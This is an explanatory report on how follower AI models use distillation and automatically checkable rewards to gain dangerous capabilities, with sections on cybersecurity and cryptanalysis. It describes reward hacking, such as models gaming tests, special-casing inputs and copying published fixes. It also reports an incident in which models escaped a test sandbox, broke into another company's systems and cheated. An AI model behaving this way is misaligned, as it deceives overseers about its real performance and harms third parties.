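# Automatic checking of dangerous AI capabilities and what it lets follower models teach themselves

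## What are follower models, and what does it mean for success to be checkable?

A follower model is a language model whose developer is behind the leading companies and trains it partly on the outputs of stronger models, called teachers. Followers matter for AI safety because the leading companies restrict what their models will do in areas such as hacking and biology, while a follower may have few or no restrictions. Copying a teacher can bring a follower close to the teacher's level, but to surpass it, the follower needs another source of information about which of its attempts work. A computer can supply that information for attack software, but testing a biological procedure usually takes a physical experiment.

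### How a language model learns

Training begins with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next word or piece of a word in a very large amount of text by adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine its behavior, also called weights). For a leading model, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts. The result is a base model, which contains a great deal of knowledge but only continues the text it receives. For example, a base model asked for the capital of France may respond with a question about the capital of Germany, because quiz questions on the internet tend to come in lists (Verma 2026, *What Broke & Why*, a handbook on training methods).

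The next stage is imitation, or supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects requests paired with good responses and trains the model to reproduce them. This works well for teaching the form of a task but less well for teaching judgment. Verma trained a model to use a search engine from thousands of expert examples, including many in which the expert judged the results inadequate and searched again. Given a real question, the model wrote a well-formed query, got mediocre results and answered without searching again.

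Reinforcement learning comes after that. The model makes its own attempts at a task, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The scores can come from people's preferences, from a second model that predicts those preferences, or from a program that tests the outcome. Using a program this way is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Developers often repeat these stages. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its R1 reasoning model with imitation, then reinforcement learning, then imitation of the model's own best outputs, and then more reinforcement learning.

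### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. In its simplest form, it is the imitation stage with a stronger model in place of the human expert. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a small case from November 2024, in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, a reasoning model from the US company OpenAI. They translated the answers with a cheaper OpenAI model, assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used them to train Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Distillation is economically appealing because a developer pays for an expensive answer once and can train on it as often as it likes. A developer may need even fewer than 5,000 answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models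 on as few as 1,000 examples.

Most distillation is uncontroversial. The leading companies distill their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run, and the technique is not illegal. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model, which the terms of the US companies OpenAI and Anthropic restrict. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic counted over 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. It competes with all three and identified them mainly from its own traffic records, though other companies corroborated its findings in some cases.

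Some of that traffic went beyond collecting answers to copy. DeepSeek had Claude grade responses against written criteria, so Claude was in effect providing the scores for reinforcement learning. Anthropic also describes developers using Claude to generate tens of thousands of practice tasks. A follower can therefore get help from a teacher with every part of its later training. But the teacher's grades contain its mistakes, and a follower trained on them has no independent way of detecting those mistakes.

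It is unclear how much of the followers' progress comes from distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Outsiders can't easily test either account because developers seldom publish a full list of what they trained on.

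### The followers at the end of 2026

Most of the prominent followers are Chinese, and most of them release open-weight models, meaning anyone can download the parameters, run the model and train it further. Moonshot makes the Kimi models, Alibaba makes Qwen, and Z.ai makes GLM. DeepSeek and the phone maker Xiaomi also have models near the top of the open-weight rankings. The terms "follower" and "open-weight" overlap only partly, since Alibaba offers some Qwen models only as a paid service, and American companies such as Amazon release open weights too. But researchers can test public models far more easily than they can trace training data, so the gap between open-weight and closed models is the best available measure of how far behind followers are.

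That gap is the lag, the time between a capability's appearance in the best closed models and its appearance in a follower. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated it with its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, the researchers took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date on which the leading model was not clearly better. The lag averaged four months. To decide whether an open-weight model had caught up, the researchers resampled the benchmark data many times and checked whether it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. When they instead required it to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months.

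The average gap was 8 points (90% confidence interval: 7 to 11). That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, 2026, scored 151.6, while GPT-5.5, released three days later, scored 158.2.

More recent figures are in the same range. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index and found that on December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro also shows how much a developer can gain without pretraining a new model. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that it is a version of July's Kimi K3 with further training after the pretraining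 stage. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November.

On some measures the gap is very small. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3.1 Pro 55 points in October, against 58 for the best closed model and 53 for several other leading ones (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

Such scores probably make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. Developers can tune a model to public benchmarks, and Epoch AI warns that open-weight developers plausibly do so more aggressively. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, found a lag of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. The lag also varies by subject. In hacking, it was six to seven months in October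 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. "Some months" is a fair summary of the general lag, but it is an average over many skills, and the lag in any particular dangerous skill may be different.

### What makes success checkable

A verifier is a procedure that decides, without human judgment, whether an attempt succeeded. *DéjàQ* (2026), a paper on generating training problems, defines it formally in the usual way, as a function *r*(*x*, *y*) that takes a task *x* and an attempt *y* and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. The function may compare a mathematical answer with a known solution or run code against a set of tests.

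Many tasks have no such function. For an essay or a business plan, developers often have another language model grade the attempt against a list of criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that this extends reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks but makes it depend heavily on the quality of the grader. Some researchers call the grading model a verifier too. Unlike a test suite, which runs the attempt, a grading model normally only reads it. Reading a plan for doing something in the physical world can show that it resembles successful plans, which is weaker than knowing that it works.

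In one software security task, a model receives the source code of a program that opens image files and has to write a file that makes the program crash at a particular line. To check an attempt, a computer opens the file with the program. A debugging tool records where the program stopped, and a short script compares that line with the target. The check takes seconds and needs no expert, and a failed attempt does no damage. The developer can run the check on a thousand machines at once.

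In a biology task, the model might have to write instructions for growing a certain type of cell. No computer can run these instructions, so somebody has to thaw the cells, prepare the liquid they grow in, put the dish in an incubator and check over several days whether the cells have multiplied. If the cells die, the instructions may be wrong, but a contaminated bottle or a handling mistake could also be the cause. The result from one dish is therefore uncertain, and a careful experimenter would repeat the test.

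The difference becomes large because reinforcement learning needs many attempts. Suppose a training run requires 10,000 scored attempts. At five seconds per check, one computer can check them all in about 14 hours. For the cell culture, a laboratory would have to prepare and inspect 10,000 dishes, or more if it repeated those with uncertain results.

A quick and reliable check can still test the wrong thing. A crash at the right line proves that the program has a flaw there, but not that an attacker could use the flaw to take control of the computer. For someone who wants a working attack, the crash is only a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the result that matters. Verma describes a run in which the training score held steady at 0.50 while the model's real accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Checkability is therefore a matter of degree, and depends on how much of the real goal the automatic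 test covers as well as how fast it is.

### Two ways of holding followers back

Governments and companies have tried to slow followers down. Export controls are legal limits on sending chips, equipment, software or model access to foreign buyers or users. The United States bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, reported a new rule of November 16, 2026 against getting around the ban by renting computing power in third countries.

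Output protection is any measure to stop others from learning from a model's answers, such as blocking topics, hiding the model's reasoning or detecting bulk querying. Anthropic, for example, scans its traffic for signs of distillation, has tightened checks on some types of account, and is working on ways to make Claude's outputs less useful as training data.

Export controls mainly restrict computing power, which a follower needs for pretraining and for making and scoring its own attempts. Output protection restricts what a follower can copy. Neither directly limits a follower's access to a verifier.

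### What "catching up" can mean

People who say that followers have caught up, or soon will, can mean different achievements. The least demanding achievement is to match the teacher's public outputs, which are the answers an ordinary customer can get. Distillation aims at this, and the general indexes come closest to measuring it.

A follower could do that and still be less capable than the teacher is with its safeguards off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. When those safeguards work, a competitor who asks about such subjects gets refusals, which teach a follower very little about them. But users can sometimes get a harmful answer by rephrasing a request or splitting it into harmless-looking steps. Leading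 companies also have unreleased models, which no public comparison includes.

The hardest achievement is to surpass the teacher, so that the follower can do things the teacher could not do even without safeguards. More copying will not achieve this, because the follower has to discover something that the teacher's outputs do not contain. Its developer also needs a way to recognize the discovery.

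In a dangerous subject, a follower can give the public more help than its teacher does, even when its underlying ability is well below the teacher's. A teacher that refuses to write an attack is less useful to a criminal than a weaker follower that complies. Anthropic argues that models built through illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Users can also remove safeguards more easily from an open-weight model than from a closed one, and the developer cannot recall an open-weight model after release.

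Whether followers can exceed that underlying ability depends on the verifiers available to them. If verifiers exist mainly in subjects where the possible harm is limited, output protection could keep much of its effect in the most dangerous subjects. If verifiers exist in those subjects too, blocking the teacher's answers would only delay a follower that has enough computing power to practice. The question is therefore whether followers can train themselves in the most dangerous subjects, and what the answer means for export controls and output protection.

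## Why can a student with an automatic check outgrow its teacher?

A follower model that practices against a verifier can keep improving after it has nothing left to copy from its teacher. This only works if the follower succeeds at least occasionally at the start and the verifier is hard to fool.

### Where imitation stops

Imitation training makes the student more likely to give the teacher's answers. At best, the student gives each answer exactly as often as the teacher does. If the teacher solves a type of problem in 30% of its attempts, a perfect imitator also solves it in 30%, because it reproduces the teacher's mistakes along with its successes.

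Imitation can even make a student worse. In *Compete Then Collaborate* (2026), two coding models were trained on solutions written by Claude, Codex and Grok. The smaller model's score on a set of basic Python problems fell from 76.7% to between 69.3% and 74.0%, depending on the teacher. The larger model's score fell from 82.0% to 80.0% at best. Both students were already competent at such problems, so the teachers had little to add.

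There are two ways around the ceiling, and one is voting. Suppose a teacher answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time. The majority of three independent answers will be correct 64.8% of the time, and more answers raise the figure further. A student that learns the majority answers will beat the teacher's average answer. *Transcendence* (2024) shows that a student of several experts can get the same benefit without an explicit vote, if it favors its most probable outputs when it answers. But voting only removes scattered mistakes. If the teacher is right just 40% of the time, the majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, so voting makes things worse on questions the teacher usually gets wrong.

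The other way is filtering. A developer can ask the teacher for many attempts at each problem, test them all and train the student only on those that pass. *TREK* (2026) does this to prepare the student for reinforcement learning. The student then sees a better selection of answers than the teacher normally gives, but the improvement comes from the test, so filtering already depends on a verifier. It also yields nothing on problems the teacher never solves.

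### Learning from a group of attempts

Reinforcement learning dispenses with the teacher's answer as a target. The most common method for language models is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used for R1. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break it into four steps:

1. **Sample.** The student makes a group of separate attempts at the same task, say 16. The attempts differ because the model chooses its words partly at random.
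2. **Score.** The verifier gives each attempt 1 for success or 0 for failure. Suppose two succeed.
3. **Subtract the mean.** The mean score is 2/16, or 0.125. Each success therefore gets 0.875 and each failure gets −0.125. These differences are called advantages. Many versions of the method also divide them by the standard deviation of the group's scores.
4. **Update.** Training adjusts the parameters so that attempts with positive advantages become more likely and attempts with negative advantages become less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

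Subtracting the mean gives more weight to rare successes. If 14 of the 16 attempts had succeeded, each success would have earned only 0.125.

The verifier scores the student's solutions without reference to the teacher. If the student happens to find a solution that the teacher could not have written, the verifier scores it like any other success, and the student becomes more likely to produce it again. Programs that learned Go from the results of their own games surpassed human players in this way.

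A student can also learn from its failed attempts. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) compared GRPO with a simpler method in which the model imitates its own successful attempts. A small model solved puzzles by shortening strings of symbols according to fixed rules, so every step could be checked. Imitation improved faster at first and then leveled off, while GRPO kept improving. Successful attempts often contained an invalid step that happened to do no harm, and imitation copied it with the rest. GRPO makes a step less likely if it appears more often in failures than in successes.

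A student learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails, because the mean is 0, every advantage is 0, and the parameters do not change. It also learns nothing when every attempt succeeds, because every advantage is again 0. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the report on Xiaomi's current models, describes discarding both kinds of group so that they do not take up space in training. A student can therefore learn only from tasks that it solves some of the time, and its developer has to find harder tasks as it improves.

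### What the teacher's answers buy

If the student's success rate on a task is *s* and the group has *G* attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*G*. For a success rate of 0.5% and a group of 16, that is 7.7%. About 12 groups in 13 contain only failures, and the computing power used on them is wasted. If the student first imitates a teacher and its success rate rises to 5%, the chance of at least one success rises to 56%.

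The effect is even larger in Rad and colleagues' mathematical model of GRPO, where the probability *p* of a wrong answer falls at a rate proportional to [*p*(1 − *p*)]^1.5 if the verifier is perfect. It falls about 30 times as fast at a 5% success rate as at 0.5%. If the success rate is exactly zero, learning never starts.

A developer without a teacher could compensate with more computing power, up to a point. At a success rate of 0.5%, a group of 164 attempts has the same 56% chance of including at least one success. At a success rate of one in a million, the group would need about 820,000 attempts to have that chance. Teacher outputs are therefore most valuable for tasks that the student almost never solves alone.

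Experiments on programming show how much the starting point matters. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) compares reinforcement learning from different starting points, using problems from the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics. When the model had not imitated teachers, 30 training steps raised its score from 21.7% to 24.9%. After first training on the teachers' solutions for one, two or three passes, it reached 43.0%, 47.1% and 48.7% in the same number of steps. A much longer run might have narrowed the gap.

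Imitation often accounts for most of the improvement, as in *X-Coder* (2026), where reinforcement learning then raised a 14-billion-parameter model from 64.2% to 67.5% on a set of competition problems. In *Compete Then Collaborate*, however, imitation cut a student's score from 5.9% to 2.9% on problems harder than the basic Python ones, while reinforcement learning on the same material raised it to 7.4%. Those percentages are consistent with a test of only 68 problems, in which case the gain from 5.9% to 7.4% would be a single problem.

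A developer can also combine the verifier's signal with the teacher's. *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses the verifier to decide how far to push the student in the direction of the teacher's preferences, which can be further than the teacher itself goes. The teacher's preferences were a useful guide because they agreed with the verifier on average throughout training, but pushing too far made the student exaggerate the teacher's habits.

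### Xiaomi's small student

Xiaomi has published a clear example of distillation followed by practice. The company started with Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters, and trained it to imitate 77.4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) generated by Xiaomi's own much larger MiMo models. The data covered coding, cybersecurity, office work and visual design. Xiaomi then ran GRPO separately in each subject, using about 3,000 tasks in coding and about 1,000 in cybersecurity.

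| Test | Original model | After distillation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo Cyber Bench (mini) | 5.7 | 31.3 | 47.0 |
| MiMo Code Bench (mini) | 19.5 | 51.6 | 59.9 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 32.0 | 44.6 | 47.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 60.0 | 61.1 | 66.2 |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | 27.0 | 37.1 | 52.8 |

The cybersecurity result fits the cold-start calculation. The original model could rarely reproduce a known software flaw. Distillation made success fairly common, and reinforcement learning against an automatic check then added another 15.7 points. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing bugs in real software, distillation added almost nothing and reinforcement learning added 5.1 points. Reinforcement learning raised scores on all 11 tests that Xiaomi reported.

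The two tests with "MiMo" in their names are Xiaomi's own, and their tasks resemble the training tasks. The score on the public SWE-bench Pro rose by only 3.0 points in the second stage. Xiaomi graded the command-line practice tasks against written criteria, and this less strict feedback led to a large gain on Terminal Bench, which tests command-line work.

Xiaomi compared the student only with the original model in this experiment, so the results show that a student can improve well beyond the level it reached through distillation, but not that it outperformed its teacher.

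### When the verifier makes mistakes

We have assumed so far that the verifier is always right. Real verifiers accept some wrong attempts and reject some correct ones, and the consequences depend on whether the student can predict these errors.

Suppose first that it can't. Let *t* be the true positive rate, meaning the share of correct attempts that the verifier accepts, and let *f* be the false positive rate. If a fraction *s* of the student's attempts are correct, the mean score is *st* + (1 − *s*)*f*. A correct attempt scores *t* on average and a wrong one scores *f*, so subtracting the mean gives these average advantages:

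- Correct attempt: *t* − [*st* + (1 − *s*)*f*] = (1 − *s*)(*t* − *f*)
- Wrong attempt: *f* − [*st* + (1 − *s*)*f*] = −*s*(*t* − *f*)

If a fraction *s* of the student's attempts are correct, a perfect verifier would give correct attempts an advantage of 1 − *s* and wrong ones −*s*. Verifier errors multiply both by *t* − *f*, where *t* is the fraction of correct attempts the verifier accepts and *f* is the fraction of wrong ones it accepts. A verifier that accepts 90% of correct attempts and 10% of wrong ones leaves 80% of the learning signal. If it accepts both equally often, there is no signal, and if it accepts wrong attempts more often, training makes the student worse. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that the factor is exact when training only subtracts the mean. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of the signal but not its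 direction.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by corrupting the scores of a model that was learning to write Python. The model improved when *t* − *f* was positive and got worse when it was negative. In other experiments, models tolerated random errors surprisingly well. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which a Qwen model rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test even though the experimenters had reversed the scores on 40% of the training questions. With correct scores, it reached 75.9%. But a Llama model collapsed when they reversed 30%, so the formula doesn't fully explain the results.

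Errors that the student can exploit are much more dangerous. If 1% of attempts at a hard task succeed, a verifier that accepts every correct attempt and 2% of the wrong ones will accept 100 correct and 198 wrong attempts out of 10,000. About two thirds of the rewarded attempts are then wrong.

Training can survive the 198 errors if they are random. Each wrong approach earns a reward only 2% of the time, while a correct approach earns one every time, so the factor *t* − *f* is 0.98. A group of 16 has a 27% chance of including at least one undeserved reward and only a 15% chance of including a real success, which means many individual updates point the wrong way. Averaged over enough groups, the updates still point toward correct answers.

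Now suppose that all 198 errors come from one trick, such as ending the test program early so that it reports success. The trick earns a reward every time, as a correct solution does, and at the start the student uses it twice as often as it finds a correct solution. In Rad and colleagues' model, when several approaches always earn the reward, the one that was most common at the start eventually replaces the others. Here that would be the trick, so the student's score would approach 100% while its real success rate approached zero.

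The risk of rewarding wrong attempts is greatest on the tasks that matter most for surpassing a teacher, because real successes are rarest there. With the same verifier, the share of rewarded attempts that are wrong falls from 80% to 28% when the true success rate rises from 0.5% to 5%. By raising the student's success rate, distillation therefore makes rewards both more frequent and more often correct.

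Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) produced such failures deliberately in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained models to add decimal numbers, using a verifier that also accepted any answer containing a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the models learned to begin with it and mostly still did the sum properly, but they stopped improving early. When it was "python", they learned to write fake code followed by a made-up result. By Gupta and Joshi's account, accuracy ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with a perfect verifier. The false positive rate was very low at the start, so measuring it before training would have given a developer little warning.

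### How often real tests reward wrong answers

Software tests written for ordinary purposes also have errors. Rajan (2026) examined 49 bug-repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, tried to write repairs that would pass each task's tests without fixing the bug. Rajan ran every passing repair alongside the official fix and counted it only if the two behaved differently. By this standard, a wrong repair passed the tests on 22.4% of the tasks. Without the comparison, the figure would have been 28.6%, because on three tasks the supposed cheat was the official fix.

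When Rajan substituted a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, the share rose to 57.8%. Some of these repairs differed from the official fix only in cases that the bug report didn't mention, and on 21.8% of tasks they differed in a case that the report did mention. The rise still suggests that a test suite adequate for a weak student may become inadequate later in that student's training.

Those figures describe what deliberate cheating can get past the tests. Rajan checked ordinary attempts, using 873 repairs from the training data of an open coding model. All of them had passed their tests and differed in their text from the official fix. A reviewing model judged 6.9% of them to be wrong, and 5.4% in a second training set. One wrong repair contained a special case for the exact input that the test used. Another detected the test's random numbers and looked up the answers in a table. No person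 labeled the repairs, and different model reviews of the first set gave rates from 6.4% to 10.5%.

It is less clear whether such errors spoil training. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a small coding model twice on the same 250 problems, once with their original tests (about three per problem) and once with about a hundred different tests per problem. The weaker tests inflated the training score by 8.37 points, and about half of the undeserved rewards went to programs that were actually wrong. Yet the two versions differed by only 0.20 points on new problems, and the share of undeserved rewards did not grow during training. The model seems to have kept making its existing mistakes without learning to exploit the tests. It had only 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps, so a stronger model might have behaved differently.

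Xiaomi's larger models found shortcuts. When asked to repair a bug, they sometimes downloaded a newer version of the same software and copied the published fix. The developers cut off network access, deleted leftover files and had another agent search for further loopholes until it found none. In the final run, confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts.

A student can also learn to cheat from its teacher. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which six models imitated recorded attempts, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Keeping only the recordings of real successes prevented this. The survey also found that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, mostly on mathematics, so it is uncertain how far any of these results extend to other models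 and subjects.

### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Some researchers doubt that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives a model new abilities. They think it only makes the model more reliable at what it could already do occasionally.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence. It uses pass@*k*, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts is correct. Models did better after reinforcement learning when they had one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another run, the single-attempt score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share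 that the model could solve in 256 attempts fell. Training had made the model rely on a few approaches that usually worked and abandon others that it occasionally needed.

Distillation had the opposite effect in the same study. A distilled model beat the original at every number of attempts, which suggests that it learned approaches from its teacher that the original lacked.

The replies use longer training, other kinds of task, or both. *ProRL* (2025) argued that prolonged training does make new problems solvable. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) points out that ProRL's evidence came from tasks on which the original model did poorly, in particular a type of letter puzzle. It adds a family of artificial puzzles that a model learned to solve completely when trained in stages.

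*AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) started from a distilled model, as a follower would. After reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter version solved 30 problems in one programming test set and 23 in another, all of which the distilled model had failed in 64 attempts. *KARL* (2026) reports that a trained version of the open-weight model GLM 4.5 Air scored higher with two attempts than the original did with sixteen.

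Neither comparison refutes Yue and colleagues, whose original models often needed more than 64 attempts to catch up with the trained ones. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) propose in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* that both sides are right about different tasks. They studied a model that could search for information over several rounds. On questions where the second search depended on the result of the first, the trained model's lead grew with the number of attempts. Training the model to imitate expert solutions to the same problems reduced the number of questions it could solve. But with reinforcement learning, the model gained only five questions out of 100 and lost one, again with 64 attempts.

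Abdulsalam and colleagues provide the strongest counterexample. In their symbol puzzles, the original model solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts, while the trained model solved some of them within 16 attempts. The trained model combined several simple steps into one valid larger step that its earlier training had never contained. The researchers found a similar effect in a 4-billion-parameter language model that simplified logic circuits. However, the larger steps never reliably appeared when the original model's training data contained simple steps but few sequences of them.

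No finite number of attempts can prove that an ability is absent, since a language model gives almost any text at least a tiny probability. The practical question is how many attempts a success takes. If a task has two stages and a model succeeds at each 1% of the time, it completes the whole task about once in 10,000 attempts. If practice on the separate stages raises each success rate to 50%, it completes the task about once in four. Training that only makes existing skills more reliable can therefore make a task feasible that previously took too many attempts to be practical.

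The limit that Yue and colleagues found is set by what the student could already do in hundreds of attempts before reinforcement learning, not by the teacher's level. For example, a teacher might solve 45% of a set of problems on the first try, while its distilled student solves 35% on the first try and 65% within 256 tries. If practice made the student reliable on half of the additional problems, it would solve 50% on the first try and overtake the teacher without gaining any new ability. That may be optimistic for the methods Yue and colleagues tested, all of which left a gap of more than 40 points between the trained model's first-try score and the original model's score within 256 tries. To solve problems that neither it nor the teacher could solve in hundreds of attempts, the student would probably need to combine skills in the way that Abdulsalam and colleagues observed. So far, the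 clearest evidence for that comes from small models and artificial tasks.

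## How checkable is success in each dangerous domain?

A student model can surpass its teacher by practicing against a verifier, but dangerous domains differ greatly in how well a verifier can judge success. In codebreaking, the check is nearly perfect whenever someone can run the attack. In AI research, persuasion and chemistry, a computer can check only some steps, and often not the ones that matter most.

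### Eight conditions

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to solve it. Wei lists five conditions that make a task verifiable in this sense, and each suggests a simple test.

1. **Objective.** Everyone agrees on what a good solution is. To test this, give two experts the same attempt and all the evidence about it, and see whether they reach the same verdict.
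2. **Fast.** Wei asks for a check that takes a few seconds. Time one check, including any experiment it needs.
3. **Scalable.** The developer can check many solutions at once. Ask what 1,000 simultaneous checks would require. Rented computers are easy to get, while trained people and laboratory benches are not.
4. **Low in noise.** The verdict closely follows the quality of the solution. Check the same attempt several times, then examine some accepted attempts to see whether they really solved the task.
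5. **Graded.** The check can rank solutions. Take two failed attempts, one of them nearly right, and see whether the scores differ.

Running more experiments in parallel can't fully make up for slow checks, because each training step starts from the parameters that the previous step produced. If a check takes five days and training needs 200 steps, the run will last about 1,000 days. Using fewer, larger steps would shorten it only up to a point.

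Partial credit matters most on hard tasks, where it lets a student model learn even from a group of attempts that all fail. Wei accepts that most benchmarks are pass-or-fail, but points out that a developer can average the results over many examples.

Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the popular benchmarks, nearly all of which are easy to verify. But Wei notes that a benchmark without the first four properties would be unlikely to become popular, so there are few hard-to-check benchmarks for comparison. The rule also leaves out the student's starting ability, without which practice never begins. The conditions are therefore more useful for listing what practice requires than for predicting what AI will master.

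Wei was writing about AI training in general. Dangerous domains need three more conditions:

6. **Task supply.** The developer needs many different tasks, from easy to hard. Ask whether it could produce several thousand, each with a working check, without having an expert prepare every one.
7. **Safe to run.** Imagine that an attempt fails in the worst possible way, then that it succeeds completely. Ask whether either outcome could hurt anyone.
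8. **Close to harm.** Assume that the verifier has accepted an attempt, and list what an attacker would still have to do to cause damage.

Safety is a constraint even when everything happens on computers. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026. Models taking an internal hacking test escaped their isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the internet. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

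A check can be free of noise and still be far from harm, like the crash test, which confirms a software flaw but not a usable attack. CSIS compares what an attacker still needs to the missing rungs of a ladder. A state laboratory may need only the rung that AI supplies, while a novice may lack most of the others too. The result of the closeness test therefore depends on the attacker.

All of these properties can change. Wei observes that people can make checking easier through advance work, such as preparing an answer key or a thorough set of tests. A follower benefits whenever somebody else publishes such work.

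### Cryptanalysis

Cryptanalysis is the search for ways to defeat encryption, digital signatures and similar methods. Most of these rely on a secret number called a key, and an attack that recovers the key is easy to check. The developer picks a random key, encrypts some text with it and compares the model's answer with the key. Even someone who doesn't know the key can check a proposed one by encrypting a known message with it and comparing the result with the original encrypted text. For a cipher that handles text in blocks of 128 bits, a wrong key would match on one block about once in 2^128 tries, and checking a second block removes any practical doubt.

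*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) contains 191 tasks built on this principle. The model reads the source code of a cryptographic scheme and submits a program that attacks it. A separate checking program holds the secrets and answers only the requests that the rules allow, such as encrypting a text of the attacker's choice. The checking program confirms a success, with no person or language model as grader, by running the attack again with new random secrets, so a memorized key doesn't work.

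Five models tried to break the 49 schemes that already had known practical attacks. The open-weight GLM-5.2 broke 32 of them, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, broke 42. The models may have recalled some attacks from memory, but they also found weaknesses that the researchers believe nobody had reported. Two Claude models independently worked out how to recover the full 128-bit key of an encryption scheme called SpoC.

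The supply of tasks is more limited. Changing a cipher's key does not create a new task, because a model that can break the cipher with one key can usually break it with another. Fluri and colleagues drew mainly on four US government competitions, the first of which began in 1997, and still collected fewer than 200 schemes. They added easier versions of the 142 schemes without a known practical attack, for example by using shorter keys or fewer rounds of scrambling. A language model proposed many of these versions. Some contained accidental flaws that the verifier missed and the models exploited, so a model could be credited with a success without defeating the real design.

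Difficulty can also rise too steeply to give a student useful practice. According to Fluri and colleagues, the best attacks on the widely used AES cipher take about 2^16 operations for a five-round version, 2^40 for six rounds and 2^100 for seven. A computer doing 2^30 operations a second would finish the first in a fraction of a second, the second in 17 minutes and the third in 37 trillion years. A student that had mastered six rounds could not demonstrate success at seven by running such an attack.

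Success in cryptanalysis is not easy to check when nobody can run the attack. Researchers still study such attacks, partly because the ideas may lead to practical ones. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes examples of both kinds. Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, that reduced the number of operations needed to break its smallest version from an estimated 2^64 to 2^38. Claude also found a way to recover the key of LEA, a cipher for small devices, when the cipher runs for 13 of its 24 rounds. The researchers could choose a random key and confirm within hours that the attack recovered it.

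Claude's other main result was a faster attack on seven-round AES. Anthropic estimates that it is 200 to 800 times as fast as earlier attacks, but nobody can run it, because it requires the victim to encrypt 2^105 texts chosen by the attacker. Claude developed the attack in a week, and two researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

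In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) calls verification the new bottleneck, because models are even better at producing results that look real than at producing real ones. A computer-checkable proof would help with attacks like the one on AES, but an expert may still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended claim.

In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that AI had also found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to resist quantum computers, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. Both companies reported the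 findings to the government, restricted access to them, and are not publishing their methods. They plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027.

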